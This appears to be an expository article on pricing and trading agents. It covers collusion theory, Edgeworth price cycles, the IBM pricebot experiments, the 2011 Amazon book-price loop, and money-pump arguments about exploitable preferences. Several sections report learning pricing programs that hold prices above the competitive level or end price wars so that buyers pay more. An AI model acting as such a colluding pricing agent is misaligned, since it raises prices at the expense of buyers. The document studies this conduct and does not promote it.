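# Collusion and exploitable price cycles among AI agents that trade and bargain

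## What it means for trading agents to collude or to be exploited

A trading agent is a program that chooses prices, trades or offers on someone's behalf without that person approving each step. Airlines, hotels and shops have used pricing algorithms for decades, according to *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Repricing has sped up since, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a report that by 2018 the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes. Other agents trade securities or negotiate individual deals, and some of the newest run on large language models, which work from written instructions.

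When several agents trade in the same market, their prices may settle above the competitive level, so that buyers overpay. Economists study such prices as collusion. An agent may also behave so predictably that another trader can repeatedly profit from it. This exploitation has various names in decision theory, finance and computer science. The two subjects are more closely related than they appear, as a small example shows.

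### The competitive price, the monopoly price and the profit gain

In an example market, 100 buyers each want one unit of a product and will pay up to 10 for it. Two sellers offer the same product, and each unit costs them 4. All the buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

Suppose the sellers meet only once. If both charge 10, each sells 50 units and earns 50 × 6 = 300. But either seller could take all 100 buyers by charging slightly less, so prices of 10 will not hold. Neither will prices of 8 or 6. The undercutting stops at 4, where a seller that cuts its price further sells at a loss and one that raises it sells nothing. This is the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Game theorists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium and this kind of contest Bertrand competition. The monopoly price, here 10, maximizes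 the sellers' combined profit. Any price held above the competitive price is supracompetitive.

The competitive price equals cost here only because the two products are identical. If some buyers prefer one seller's version, each seller has a little market power, and even the competitive price is above cost. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the best-known experiment on pricing programs, uses this kind of market. Its competitive price is about 47 percent above cost, and the monopoly margin is about twice as large. A high margin therefore doesn't by itself show that the sellers are colluding.

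To compare markets with different costs and demand, Calvano and colleagues put profits on a common scale, the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means competitive profit, and 1 means monopoly profit. If both sellers in the example charge 7, each earns 150, and the profit gain is (150 − 0) / (300 − 0) = 0.5. Values near zero need some care because the programs in Calvano and colleagues' market choose from 15 fixed prices, which may not include the exact competitive price. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one yields a profit gain of about 0.12, and rounding it down yields about −0.02. The formula also requires cost and demand, which are known in a simulation but which someone studying a real market usually has to estimate.

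### Why repetition can hold a price up

Now suppose the two sellers meet repeatedly and neither can foresee a last round. If they knew which round was the last, they would undercut each other in it. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would undercut in that round too, and so on back to the first. Suppose also that each seller charges 10 as long as the other does, and charges 4 forever after any undercut.

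If prices move in whole units, the best undercut is 9. The seller that tries it serves all 100 buyers and earns 100 × 5 = 500 in that round, and then nothing. By staying at 10 it earns 300 in every round. Which is better depends on how much the seller cares about later rounds. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Staying at 10 is then worth

300 + 300δ + 300δ² + … = 300 / (1 − δ),

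and this is at least 500 when δ is 0.4 or more. A seller that values the next round at 0.4 of the present one, or higher, keeps to 10.

The figure of 0.4 depends heavily on prices being whole units. If a seller can cut its price by a single cent, it earns 599 by undercutting, and the threshold rises to 0.499. The threshold approaches one half as the smallest possible cut shrinks. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive that same limit for two sellers of an identical product in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. For n sellers they get 1 − 1/n. Each seller's share of the high profit shrinks as n grows, while the profit from undercutting stays the same, so three sellers need a δ of at least 0.67.

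The general condition covers all these cases. Write C for a seller's profit per round while the high price holds, D for its profit in the round in which it undercuts, and N for its profit per round in the price war that follows. The seller stays with the high price if

Suppose an agent earns C per period while colluding, D > C in the period it deviates, and N < C in every later period, when the agents compete. If it discounts future profit by a factor δ per period, it does at least as well by continuing to collude if C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

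A milder punishment makes the high price harder to sustain. If the price war in the example stops at 5, where each seller still earns 50, the δ needed to deter a cut to 9 rises from 0.40 to 200/450, or 0.44. A short punishment can also work if the sellers are more patient. One round at cost followed by a return to 10 deters the same cut if δ is at least two thirds. Ivaldi and colleagues add that once someone has undercut, the other sellers must find it in their own interest to carry out the punishment. A price war at 4 meets this requirement because a seller whose rival charges 4 cannot earn more by charging a different price.

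Pricing programs can change prices so often that impatience will hardly ever keep them competitive. If δ reflects only interest, two sellers can sustain the high price as long as the interest rate per round is below 100 percent, and three sellers can as long as it is below 50 percent. At 5 percent interest a year and one price change every ten minutes, the interest rate per round is about one millionth.

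The condition shows only that a high price is possible. Two patient sellers can just as well sustain a price of 8 or 6, or charge 4 forever. According to the folk theorem of game theory, a very wide range of outcomes can be an equilibrium of a repeated game if the players are patient enough. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little help in predicting whether a given industry will reach a collusive equilibrium, or which one, so for AI agents researchers have to study that question by experiment.

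### Tacit and explicit collusion

In explicit collusion, sellers use messages to agree on prices above the competitive level. In tacit collusion, they exchange no messages and make no agreement, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. The arithmetic above applies even when sellers have an agreement. No court will enforce a cartel's contract, so a member that has promised to charge 10 still gains 200 by charging 9, and only the prospect of losing later profits deters it from doing so. Messages mainly help sellers pick one price out of the many that patient sellers could sustain.

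The difference matters a great deal in law. It is plainly illegal for rivals to agree on prices and let software carry out the agreement. The CMA gives the example of two online poster sellers who had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon. Under UK law, it can also be illegal for rivals to pass sensitive information through a shared software supplier, even if they never contact each other directly. When programs merely react to each other in predictable ways, the UK prohibition applies only so far as their conduct amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice. Bichler and colleagues describe tacit collusion without communication as legal in most jurisdictions.

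Researchers define collusion differently, which explains some apparent disagreements about whether algorithms collude. Bichler and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any case where learning programs reach prices above the one-shot equilibrium without being programmed to. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives sellers a reason to keep prices high. Under this stricter definition, two programs that charge 10 because neither has discovered that 9 is more profitable are making a mistake, not colluding. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper on sellers that learn prices by trial and error, proves that such sellers can sustain a high price without any punishment, which it calls naive collusion. A regulator that tests for punishment would miss this pattern, even though buyers pay the same high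 price. The stricter definition still seems more useful because the two patterns break down under different conditions. Under it, any price above the competitive level is supracompetitive, but it counts as tacit collusion only if the sellers' reactions to each other keep it there.

### Exploits, and what they have to do with cartels

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the others. An exploit is a strategy that profits from another agent's predictable behaviour. If one seller in the example always charges 10, its rival can charge 9 and earn 500 in every round instead of 300, while the first seller earns nothing. If the first seller instead follows the earlier rule and starts a price war after any undercut, its behaviour is just as predictable, but a rival with a δ above 0.4 no longer gains by undercutting. Punishment keeps the buyers' price up by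 protecting each seller from exploitation by the other.

Outsiders can also undermine collusion. A third seller that enters at 9 takes the whole market, and the threat of a price war won't deter it if it can leave freely when the war starts. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that the prospect of entry also weakens discipline among the existing sellers, who have less to lose from retaliation if their profits are going to vanish anyway. Suppose δ is 0.6, which is enough for two sellers to sustain the high price. If each round also carries a one-in-four chance that entry wipes out future profits, they value the next round's profit at only 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 of this round's, which is below the one half needed to sustain the high price when they can undercut by a cent.

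So a cartel, tacit or explicit, should last only while no member and no outsider can profit by exploiting it. Simulations mostly support this. Calvano and colleagues took the strategies that their programs had settled on, computed the best response to each, and measured how much profit each program lost by not playing it. The loss was most often below 0.5 percent, and its average did not exceed 1.2 percent at any setting tested. Even a very clever opponent would therefore have gained little by exploiting the programs once they had finished learning, but the study leaves open whether it could have exploited them while they were still learning.

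*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that for most of the training period, more than half of the one-round undercuts tested were profitable, so strictly speaking the no-cheating condition failed. But the gain was at most about 1 percent. It seems that high prices can last even when undercutting is slightly profitable, at least among programs that learn too coarsely to notice the gain. They may not last if a better optimizer enters the market. In the model in *Learning to Charge More*, a single firm whose pricing rule does not put the high price first is enough to move the whole market away from that price.

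### Three things called a cycle

Writers on these subjects use the word "cycle" for three different patterns, and the loser is someone different in each.

A price cycle is a pattern of prices that repeats over time. In the example, the sellers might undercut each other from 10 to 9 to 8, down to 5, until one of them raises its price back to 10. This saw-tooth pattern is called an Edgeworth cycle. The lowest price on offer then averages 7.5 over the six rounds, compared with a competitive price of 4. The buyers lose, though a buyer who can wait for the bottom of the cycle loses much less. No trader has to be inconsistent for this to happen, and a price cycle doesn't by itself let a trader profit by buying low and selling high, because buyers may have no way to resell.

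A preference cycle is a property of a single agent. Suppose an agent prefers good A to good B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 1 each time. The agent accepts all three trades because it prefers each good it is offered to the one it holds, but it ends up with A again, and its owner has lost 3. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

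An arbitrage cycle is a loop of trades, usually with several agents, that returns more of the starting good than the trader put in. Suppose one agent gives 90 euros for 100 dollars, another gives 80 pounds for 90 euros, and a third gives 104 dollars for 80 pounds. A trader who makes all three trades gains 4 dollars. Each agent's own preferences may be consistent, since the inconsistency is between their quotes. If the pound has just fallen and 80 pounds are now worth 100 dollars, the third agent's quote is out of date, and that agent loses the 4 dollars. When a single agent quotes all three rates, the arbitrage cycle is also a money pump.

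### Finding an exploit and finding the best one

An exploit that exists may still be hard to find. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a search by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. With 100 goods, an algorithm that takes the cube of the number of goods needs a million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. An algorithm whose work doubles with each additional good needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take the same machine about 40 trillion years.

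The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether there is a loop of trades that at least doubles the stake, since a computer can check a proposed loop by multiplying its rates. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Despite decades of effort, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of the thousands of known NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

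A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions without being NP-hard. Navigation software, for example, quickly finds the shortest of astronomically many routes across a road network. Difficulty often depends on whether the task is to find some solution or the best one. Given a table of exchange rates, a standard algorithm finds a profitable loop, or establishes that there is none, in polynomial time. Finding the loop that multiplies the stake the most while passing through each good at most once is NP-hard. (Without some such limit there may be no best loop, because the trader could keep going round.) This hardness doesn't protect the agent on the other side, because a trader can take its money with any profitable loop.

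NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out an algorithm that is fast and exact on every input, but some methods may still work well on small problems or on those that come up in practice. For some NP-hard problems, a fast algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best, though for others even that is NP-hard.

All of this assumes that P, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time, is smaller than NP. The practical meaning of NP-hardness depends on this conjecture, which is still unproved. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic relative of the conjecture, VP≠VNP. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the field had regarded VP≠VNP since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P≠NP.

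## Price wars that run in circles, 1925 to 2011

Two sellers of an identical product will undercut each other until the price reaches cost and then stay there, if each could serve every buyer alone. The economist Francis Edgeworth dropped that condition in an 1897 article in Italian, which came out in English in 1925. He showed that when sellers have limited capacity, there is generally no pair of prices that both would want to keep, and proposed that prices would cycle instead.

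The example market of 100 buyers shows why. The buyers will pay up to 10, each unit costs the sellers 4, and prices are whole numbers, but now each seller has only 80 units. If both charge 4, neither earns anything. A seller that raises its price to 10 still gets the 20 buyers its rival can't supply, and earns 20 × 6 = 120, so the price won't stay at 4. It won't stay at 10 either, because each seller earns 300 there but could earn 80 × 5 = 400 by charging 9. Undercutting remains the best reply until one seller reaches 6. Its rival could then cut to 5 and earn 80, match the 6 and earn 100, or return to 10 and earn 120, so it returns to 10. The seller at 6 then moves up to 9, and the undercutting begins again.

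The sellers in this account consider only their next price. A seller who foresaw the price war might not start it, so it was unclear whether the cycle would still occur among sellers who plan ahead.

### A market with seven prices

Maskin and Tirole, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), answered that question with a model in which two firms take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed for two periods, so a firm choosing its price knows what its rival will charge that period. Its choice depends only on that price. Neither firm has a capacity limit, and each maximizes its discounted profit over an unlimited future. An equilibrium is a pair of reply rules, each of which is a best response to the other from any starting price.

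In their worked example, production costs nothing and there are seven prices, numbered from 0 to 6. Quantities are scaled to match, so 3 units sell at a price of 3, 4 units at a price of 2, and so on. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, and firms with equal prices share it. The competitive price is at or near 0 and the monopoly price is 3. The table gives two sets of replies, and each is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough.

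| Rival's current price | Profit from serving the whole market at that price | Reply in the price cycle | Reply in the constant-price equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 or 3, at random |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 5, at random | 3 |

At the start of the cycle, firm A has just raised its price to 5 and firm B is still at 0. B moves to 4 and earns 8. A cuts to 3 and earns 9, B cuts to 2 and earns 8, A cuts to 1 and earns 5, and B cuts to 0 and earns nothing. A firm that faces a price of 3 could match it and take half the monopoly profit, 4.5. But it expects its rival to undercut whatever price it sets, so it cuts to 2 and earns 8 now. Maskin and Tirole call this mistrust self-justifying, since each firm is right to expect the other to undercut it.

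When the price reaches 0, both firms want it to go back up, but each would rather the other raised its price first. The firm that jumps to 5 earns 9 + 5 = 14 as the price falls again, while the one that waited earns 8 + 8 = 16. If neither jumps, both earn nothing. In equilibrium, each firm chooses at random on its turn whether to jump. When the discount factor δ is close to 1, Maskin and Tirole's formula gives a probability of about 0.7 for jumping to 5 and 0.3 for staying at 0.

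A full cycle then lasts about 6.4 periods on average and earns the firms a combined profit of 30, or 4.7 per period, compared with 9 for a monopoly. The firms appear to be in a ruthless price war, yet they earn a little over half the monopoly profit. This is close to the least they could earn, since Maskin and Tirole prove that in any symmetric cycle, patient firms with small enough price steps together make at least about half the monopoly profit.

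### The same market with a constant price

In the last column of the table, the price settles at 3. If one firm cuts to 2, it earns 8 immediately, but its rival then cuts to 1 and takes every buyer. The first firm can do no better than return to 3, where it sells nothing for another period before its rival joins it. It earns 8 over those three periods, compared with 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 if it had stayed at 3, so a patient firm doesn't cut its price. Raising the price doesn't help either, because the rival would stay at 3 and get all the customers.

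This is tacit collusion in the sense used so far, since the firms' reactions hold the price up. But the firm that replies with 1 cuts its price to win back customers, not to punish its rival, and it needs to know only what the rival charges now. In the usual theory of repeated games, sellers have to remember who broke the pattern. A program could carry out Maskin and Tirole's rules using only a competitor's current price.

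Both equilibria exist in the same market, with the same demand, costs and patience. They differ in what a firm expects to happen if it leaves its price at 3, and either expectation is correct once both firms hold it. The two kinds of equilibrium also coexist beyond this seven-price example. With small enough price steps and δ near 1, the model always has a cycle, and it also has constant-price equilibria at a range of prices around the monopoly price. Each of these constant prices yields at least about four sevenths of the monopoly profit.

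Maskin and Tirole offer a reason to favour the constant monopoly price. Firms in the middle of a costly price war could talk and switch to an equilibrium that is better for both. The monopoly-price equilibrium is the only symmetric one that they could not improve on in this way. This is a good argument for managers who can meet, but a much weaker one for two programs that exchange no messages. For such programs, the theory leaves open whether prices will cycle or settle.

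Noel (2004), in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, computed equilibria under more realistic assumptions, including three firms, differentiated products and capacity limits, and still found cycles in many of these settings. Apparent cycles in retail petrol prices prompted his work, and researchers have since trained classifiers to recognise cycles in these prices.

### The first pricebots

In the late 1990s, researchers at IBM simulated markets in which programs set all the prices. Greenwald and Kephart (1999), in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, expected shoppers to compare prices with "shopbots" and sellers to respond with "pricebots" that set them. Their market had 1,000 buyers, each willing to pay up to 1, and five sellers with a cost of 0.5. Three quarters of the buyers went to the cheapest seller, and the rest picked a seller at random. In one set of runs, every seller used the same short-sighted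 rule of choosing the price that would earn the most if no other seller changed theirs.

The sellers fell into an endless price war, undercutting one another in steps of 0.002 from just below 1 to about 0.53. The mix of buyers determines the turning point. A seller that charges 1 keeps its one-fifth share of the random shoppers, 5 percent of the market, and earns 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 per unit sold in the whole market. The cheapest seller has 80 percent of the market and earns 0.8 × (price − 0.5). These profits are equal at a price of 0.53125. Below that, a seller earns more by giving up the bargain hunters and going back to 1. The others follow, until the last cheap seller can charge almost 1 and still be the cheapest. The random shoppers play the same role as the 20 buyers left over by limited capacity in Edgeworth's argument.

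Even so, each seller in the price war earned 0.0515 on average, about twice the 0.025 it would earn in the one-shot equilibrium, in which sellers draw their prices at random from a calculated distribution. Each would have earned 0.10 in a cartel, so the profit gain was about 0.35.

Greenwald and Kephart also tested a cruder program, the "derivative follower", which did better still. It ignores competitors and keeps moving its price in one direction until profit falls, then reverses. Five of these programs raised their prices nearly to the monopoly level and earned 0.0841 each, a profit gain of about 0.79. Greenwald and Kephart call this tacit collusion, but it would not meet the stricter definition, because programs that don't observe their rivals cannot react to being undercut.

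That weakness showed when one seller switched to a different program. In a similar five-seller market, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, found that five derivative followers earned 0.0387 each. When one of them switched to the short-sighted rule, it earned 0.0690 and the other four fell to 0.0225 each. Every seller therefore had a reason to switch, but once all five had switched, they earned only 0.0337 each.

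### What foresight did to the cycle

Programs that anticipate their rivals' replies might avoid the price wars that short-sighted programs fall into. Tesauro and Kephart (2000), in *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in agent economies*, proposed simple rules for predicting how competitors would respond. The IBM group also tried Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price it might charge, given its rival's current price.

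In a market with two sellers, Kephart and colleagues matched a Q-learner against a short-sighted program. The learner undercut as usual until its rival's price fell below 0.196. Then it dropped straight to 0.037, which was so low that the rival earned more by returning to the monopoly price of 0.5. The learner undercut that price, and the next cycle began near the monopoly level. By skipping the low-price part of the war, the learner raised its average profit from 0.0892 to 0.1089. The rival's profit rose almost as much, to 0.1076.

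With two Q-learners the cycle nearly disappeared. One ended each price war early with a sharp cut, after which the other returned its price to 0.5. In the run that Kephart and colleagues describe, prices never fell below 0.44, and the two sellers earned 0.1254 and 0.1171, together about 97 percent of what a cartel would have made. In *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Tesauro and Kephart (2002) tested pairs of learners in three model markets and report that the learned rules raised profits and damped or eliminated the price wars. The sellers' foresight left buyers worse off because it removed the low prices that the price wars had produced.

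When both sellers learn, each keeps changing the problem that the other is trying to solve, so they may never settle. Kephart and Tesauro (2000), in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, describe lopsided outcomes like the one above that never quite stop shifting. The programs also stored a value for every combination of prices, and the table became unmanageable with three or more sellers. Greenwald, Kephart and Tesauro, in *Strategic Pricebot Dynamics*, found Q-learning the most profitable of four pricing methods but said their version needed too much computation to be practical. Cheaper computing later removed much of that obstacle, and the economist Timo Klein put Q-learners in a turn-taking market like Maskin and Tirole's.

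### The 23-million-dollar textbook

The bookseller Books.com was already using a simple pricebot when the IBM group wrote. It looked up the prices at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders and charged slightly less than the lowest. Kephart and colleagues warned that if a competitor also calculated its prices on demand from everyone else's, the two programs could enter an endless loop. A similar loop occurred on Amazon in 2011, but it drove prices up.

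The original account is *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011), a blog post by a biologist. A member of his lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print text on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out how the two sellers set their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

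If bordeebook starts at a price b, profnath goes to 0.9983b and bordeebook then goes to

1.270589 × 0.9983 × b ≈ 1.2684b.

After n rounds the price is b × 1.2684ⁿ. It rises by about 27 percent a day, doubles roughly every three days and grows tenfold in under ten days. Eisen's figures fit the formula closely. Early in his watch he saw bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give a price within 50 dollars of the $23,698,655.93 peak it reached on 18 April. A starting price of about $135 would have needed only 51 rounds to get that high.

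Each rule makes some sense by itself. Eisen assumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. He guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book, so its price had to cover buying a copy from someone else, and that it relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order. The price rose exponentially because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, the product would have been below 1 and the price would have shrunk towards zero, as in an ordinary price war.

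On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Eisen assumed that someone had noticed. If both rules had stayed in force, profnath would have charged $134.74 the next day and the climb would have started again. Prices would have followed an upside-down Edgeworth cycle, rising slowly and falling suddenly. But this was not collusion in any useful sense, since neither program optimized for profit and nobody buys at a price in the millions.

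### Who can profit from a price cycle

The most obvious way to exploit an Edgeworth cycle is to wait for the price to fall. In Greenwald and Kephart's market, a bargain hunter who arrives at a random moment pays about 0.77 on average, and one who waits for the bottom pays about 0.53, or 30 percent less. In Maskin and Tirole's example, the lowest price on offer is 0 more than a third of the time. But waiting works only for goods that a buyer can store or do without for a while, and it works best when few people do it. Buyers in Greenwald and Kephart's simulation arrive at random and never time their purchases. If most of them waited for the lowest price, sellers would earn little from their high prices and would have less reason to raise prices again.

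A rival seller can time its price cuts to force its opponent to reset, as the Q-learner did. Both sellers gained in that market, at the buyers' expense. Some sellers on Amazon have since programmed deliberate resets. A rival can also gain by repricing faster. In the IBM simulations, the short-sighted seller that repriced most often earned the most, because it undercut others more often than they undercut it. That advantage lasts only until the others speed up, and Kephart and colleagues thought an arms race in repricing was inevitable.

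The Amazon loop could have been exploited in a different way. Eisen writes that he and the people he talked to began to think of ways to use prices they could predict to the fifth significant digit. If profnath's program followed the cheapest competing copy, whoever offered it, a third seller could have listed a copy at $20, waited for profnath to drop to $19.97, and bought profnath's copy for less than the cheapest used one. A minimum price in profnath's program would have prevented this, just as a maximum would have stopped the climb. Eisen concluded that neither program had such limits.

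## Money pumps and the search for profitable trading cycles, 1926 to 2022

An outsider could have profited from the two Amazon sellers because their prices were easy to predict. An outsider can take money more directly from an agent whose valuations conflict with one another. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to do this with bets in an essay he wrote in 1926.

Suppose a program values two tickets at 0.60 each. One pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays 1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells the program both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one pays out, so the program gets 1 back and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If it valued each ticket at 0.40, the bookmaker would buy both from it for 0.80 and again be sure of gaining 0.20. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Ramsey, and later Bruno de Finetti, showed that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability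 is open to one. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) requires, as part of the definition, that the bookmaker have no evidence the bettor lacks. Otherwise a loss might show only that the bettor was badly informed.

### The professor who pays for his own job

A money pump is like a Dutch book, but uses swaps instead of bets. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) describe a Mr S., who can be a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in salary. But he prefers assistant to full, because a $1,000 difference outweighs rank.

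Mr S.'s head of department notices these preferences. He charges Mr S. $25 to move from the assistant post to the associate one, and another $25 to move to the full professorship. He then remarks that Mr S. would rather be an assistant professor and offers to arrange that too. If Mr S. paid a third $25, he would be back in the post he started with, $75 poorer, and the cycle could repeat.

Davidson and colleagues, who credit the example to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, used it to make a slightly different argument, that Mr S. cannot make a rational choice because whichever job he takes, there is another he would rather have. In the book *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) doubts that they meant to prove anything from the lost money.

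Each of Mr S.'s comparisons is sensible by itself, and a program can form the same kind of preference cycle by following an ordinary-looking rule. Suppose a purchasing agent compares suppliers on price, delivery and quality, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the suppliers rank A, B, C on price, B, C, A on delivery, and C, A, B on quality. The agent then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

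### Looking ahead

The money pump described so far works on an agent that judges each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that the agent holds A and knows all the trader's offers in advance. The trader will offer to swap the agent's A for C, then C for B, both for free, and finally B for A at a charge of 1.

The agent can reason backwards from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers A to B even after paying 1. If it traded C for B, it would therefore end up with A and have paid 1. It prefers to keep C, so it would refuse that trade. The first offer is then a choice between A and C, and the agent takes C and pays nothing. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, describes the usual form of this objection as a refusal to trade at all, but on Gustafsson's analysis the agent can safely make the first trade as long as it refuses the second.

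Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, replied with a more persistent trader. In Gustafsson's presentation, the trader makes three offers in all and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. The agent will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because nothing follows it. If the agent refuses C at the start, it will accept C when the trader offers it again, and then finish with B. If it accepts C at the start, the trader offers B next. Refusing B only delays it by one round, so the agent would finish with B, while accepting B leads to an offer of A at a charge of 1, which the agent prefers to B. The first offer is therefore a choice between finishing with A less 1 and finishing with B. The agent foresees every step, but it still makes all three trades and loses 1.

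The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the agent still trusts itself to choose well after making a mistake, which gives it a reason for doubt. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, gave another problem in which looking ahead is self-defeating. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, then found a simple pump that does not need the assumption of self-trust. In this pump, the trader begins by offering to go away for a payment of 1.

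| Offer to an agent that holds A | Outcome if it accepts | Outcome if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 and keep A | A less 1 | B, through the next offer |
| Swap A for B | B | C, through the next offer |
| Swap A for C | C | A |

The agent accepts in every row, and each acceptance ends the dealings. Suppose it could reach the last row without having made a mistake. It would take C there, but then refusing B in the row above was a mistake, since it prefers B to C. So it cannot reach the last row without a mistake, and by the same reasoning it cannot reach the middle row without one. It therefore pays 1 at the outset for something it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that if small changes in price don't alter the agent's preferences, a trader can lengthen the scheme until the opening payment exceeds a million dollars.

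All this bears on the philosophical question of whether cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson says he is not arguing that anyone is likely to meet such a trader, or that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. The owner of a trading program has a more practical worry and an easy remedy, which is to make the program settle on a plan at the start and keep to it. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that a rational agent need not be resolute. Gustafsson thinks resoluteness is irrational when it means choosing against one's own preference. By the last offer in the ordinary pump, the agent can no longer keep A for free, so if it turns down a trade it prefers, it is honouring a sunk cost.

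This isn't very persuasive as advice to the program's owner, because software can keep to a rule that a person would be tempted to break, and the rule prevents the loss. Gustafsson could fairly answer that an agent that needs such a rule has something wrong with its preferences. The rule also requires the program to remember what it held before, so a program that treats every offer as new is exposed to even the simplest pump.

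### Does a careful agent have to maximize expected utility?

Money pumps are also used to argue for a larger claim, that an agent can be exploited unless it maximizes expected utility. To maximize expected utility, an agent gives each possible outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. If this claim were true, one could predict a good deal about how capable artificial agents will behave just from the fact that they avoid being exploited.

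In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences fit this description if and only if they meet four conditions. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles, among other things. Independence requires that a preference survive when both options are mixed with the same chance of a third option. Continuity requires, roughly, that no option be infinitely better or worse than another.

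Their theorem doesn't cover exploitation, so linking the two requires a money pump for each condition. Gustafsson gives money pumps for the first three conditions, but admits that the one he offers for continuity is only almost a money pump. His arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so they depend on whether a trader can really exploit an agent with incomplete preferences.

Suppose an agent rents an office for a firm that has never said how to weigh location against size. Office A is central, office B is larger, and the agent prefers neither. It isn't indifferent either, because it would still have no preference if A's rent rose by 100, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer B. The agent starts with A, swaps it for B with a trader, and then swaps B back for A at the higher rent. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but the firm now pays 100 more for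 the office it started with.

But the agent didn't have to accept the second swap. It could have a policy of refusing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It would then keep B, which is also consistent with its preferences, since it doesn't prefer the more expensive A to B.

The policy works in general if the agent foresees the offers and its strict preferences are transitive. The agent gives up A for a later choice between P and Q only if at least one of them is not worse than A. If P is worse than A, the policy forbids P and the agent must take Q. That would go against its preferences only if Q were worse than P. But then Q would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have given A up. So an agent can be safe from pumps of this kind while its preferences remain incomplete, and it is therefore not maximizing expected utility.

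Gustafsson considers a closely related policy, which he calls the Conservative Approach. He concedes that it would block his money pump for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. He argues that once A at the old rent is no longer available, the reason to reject A at the higher rent is gone, so an agent that takes it does nothing irrational at that moment. This may be right about rationality, but it is much weaker as a forecast of what a capable agent will do, since the agent has an incentive to keep the policy and loses nothing by doing so.

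A more serious difficulty is that real agents seldom know what they will be offered. Suppose the agent must choose A or B before it meets a trader. Some traders will give A with a rebate to anyone who holds B, and the rest will give B with a rebate to anyone who holds A. If both types are equally common, the agent misses a rebate half the time whichever it picks. If 60 percent of traders want B, an agent that always picks B misses only 40 percent of the rebates, and in practice it behaves as though it preferred B. A designer who knows the market therefore has some reason to give the agent a preference between A and B in advance. But missing a rebate isn't the same as being pumped, because nobody has taken anything from the agent. The incentive also depends on one type of trader being more common, so it doesn't prove that careful agents in general must end up with complete preferences.

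### Two consistent agents, one bank account

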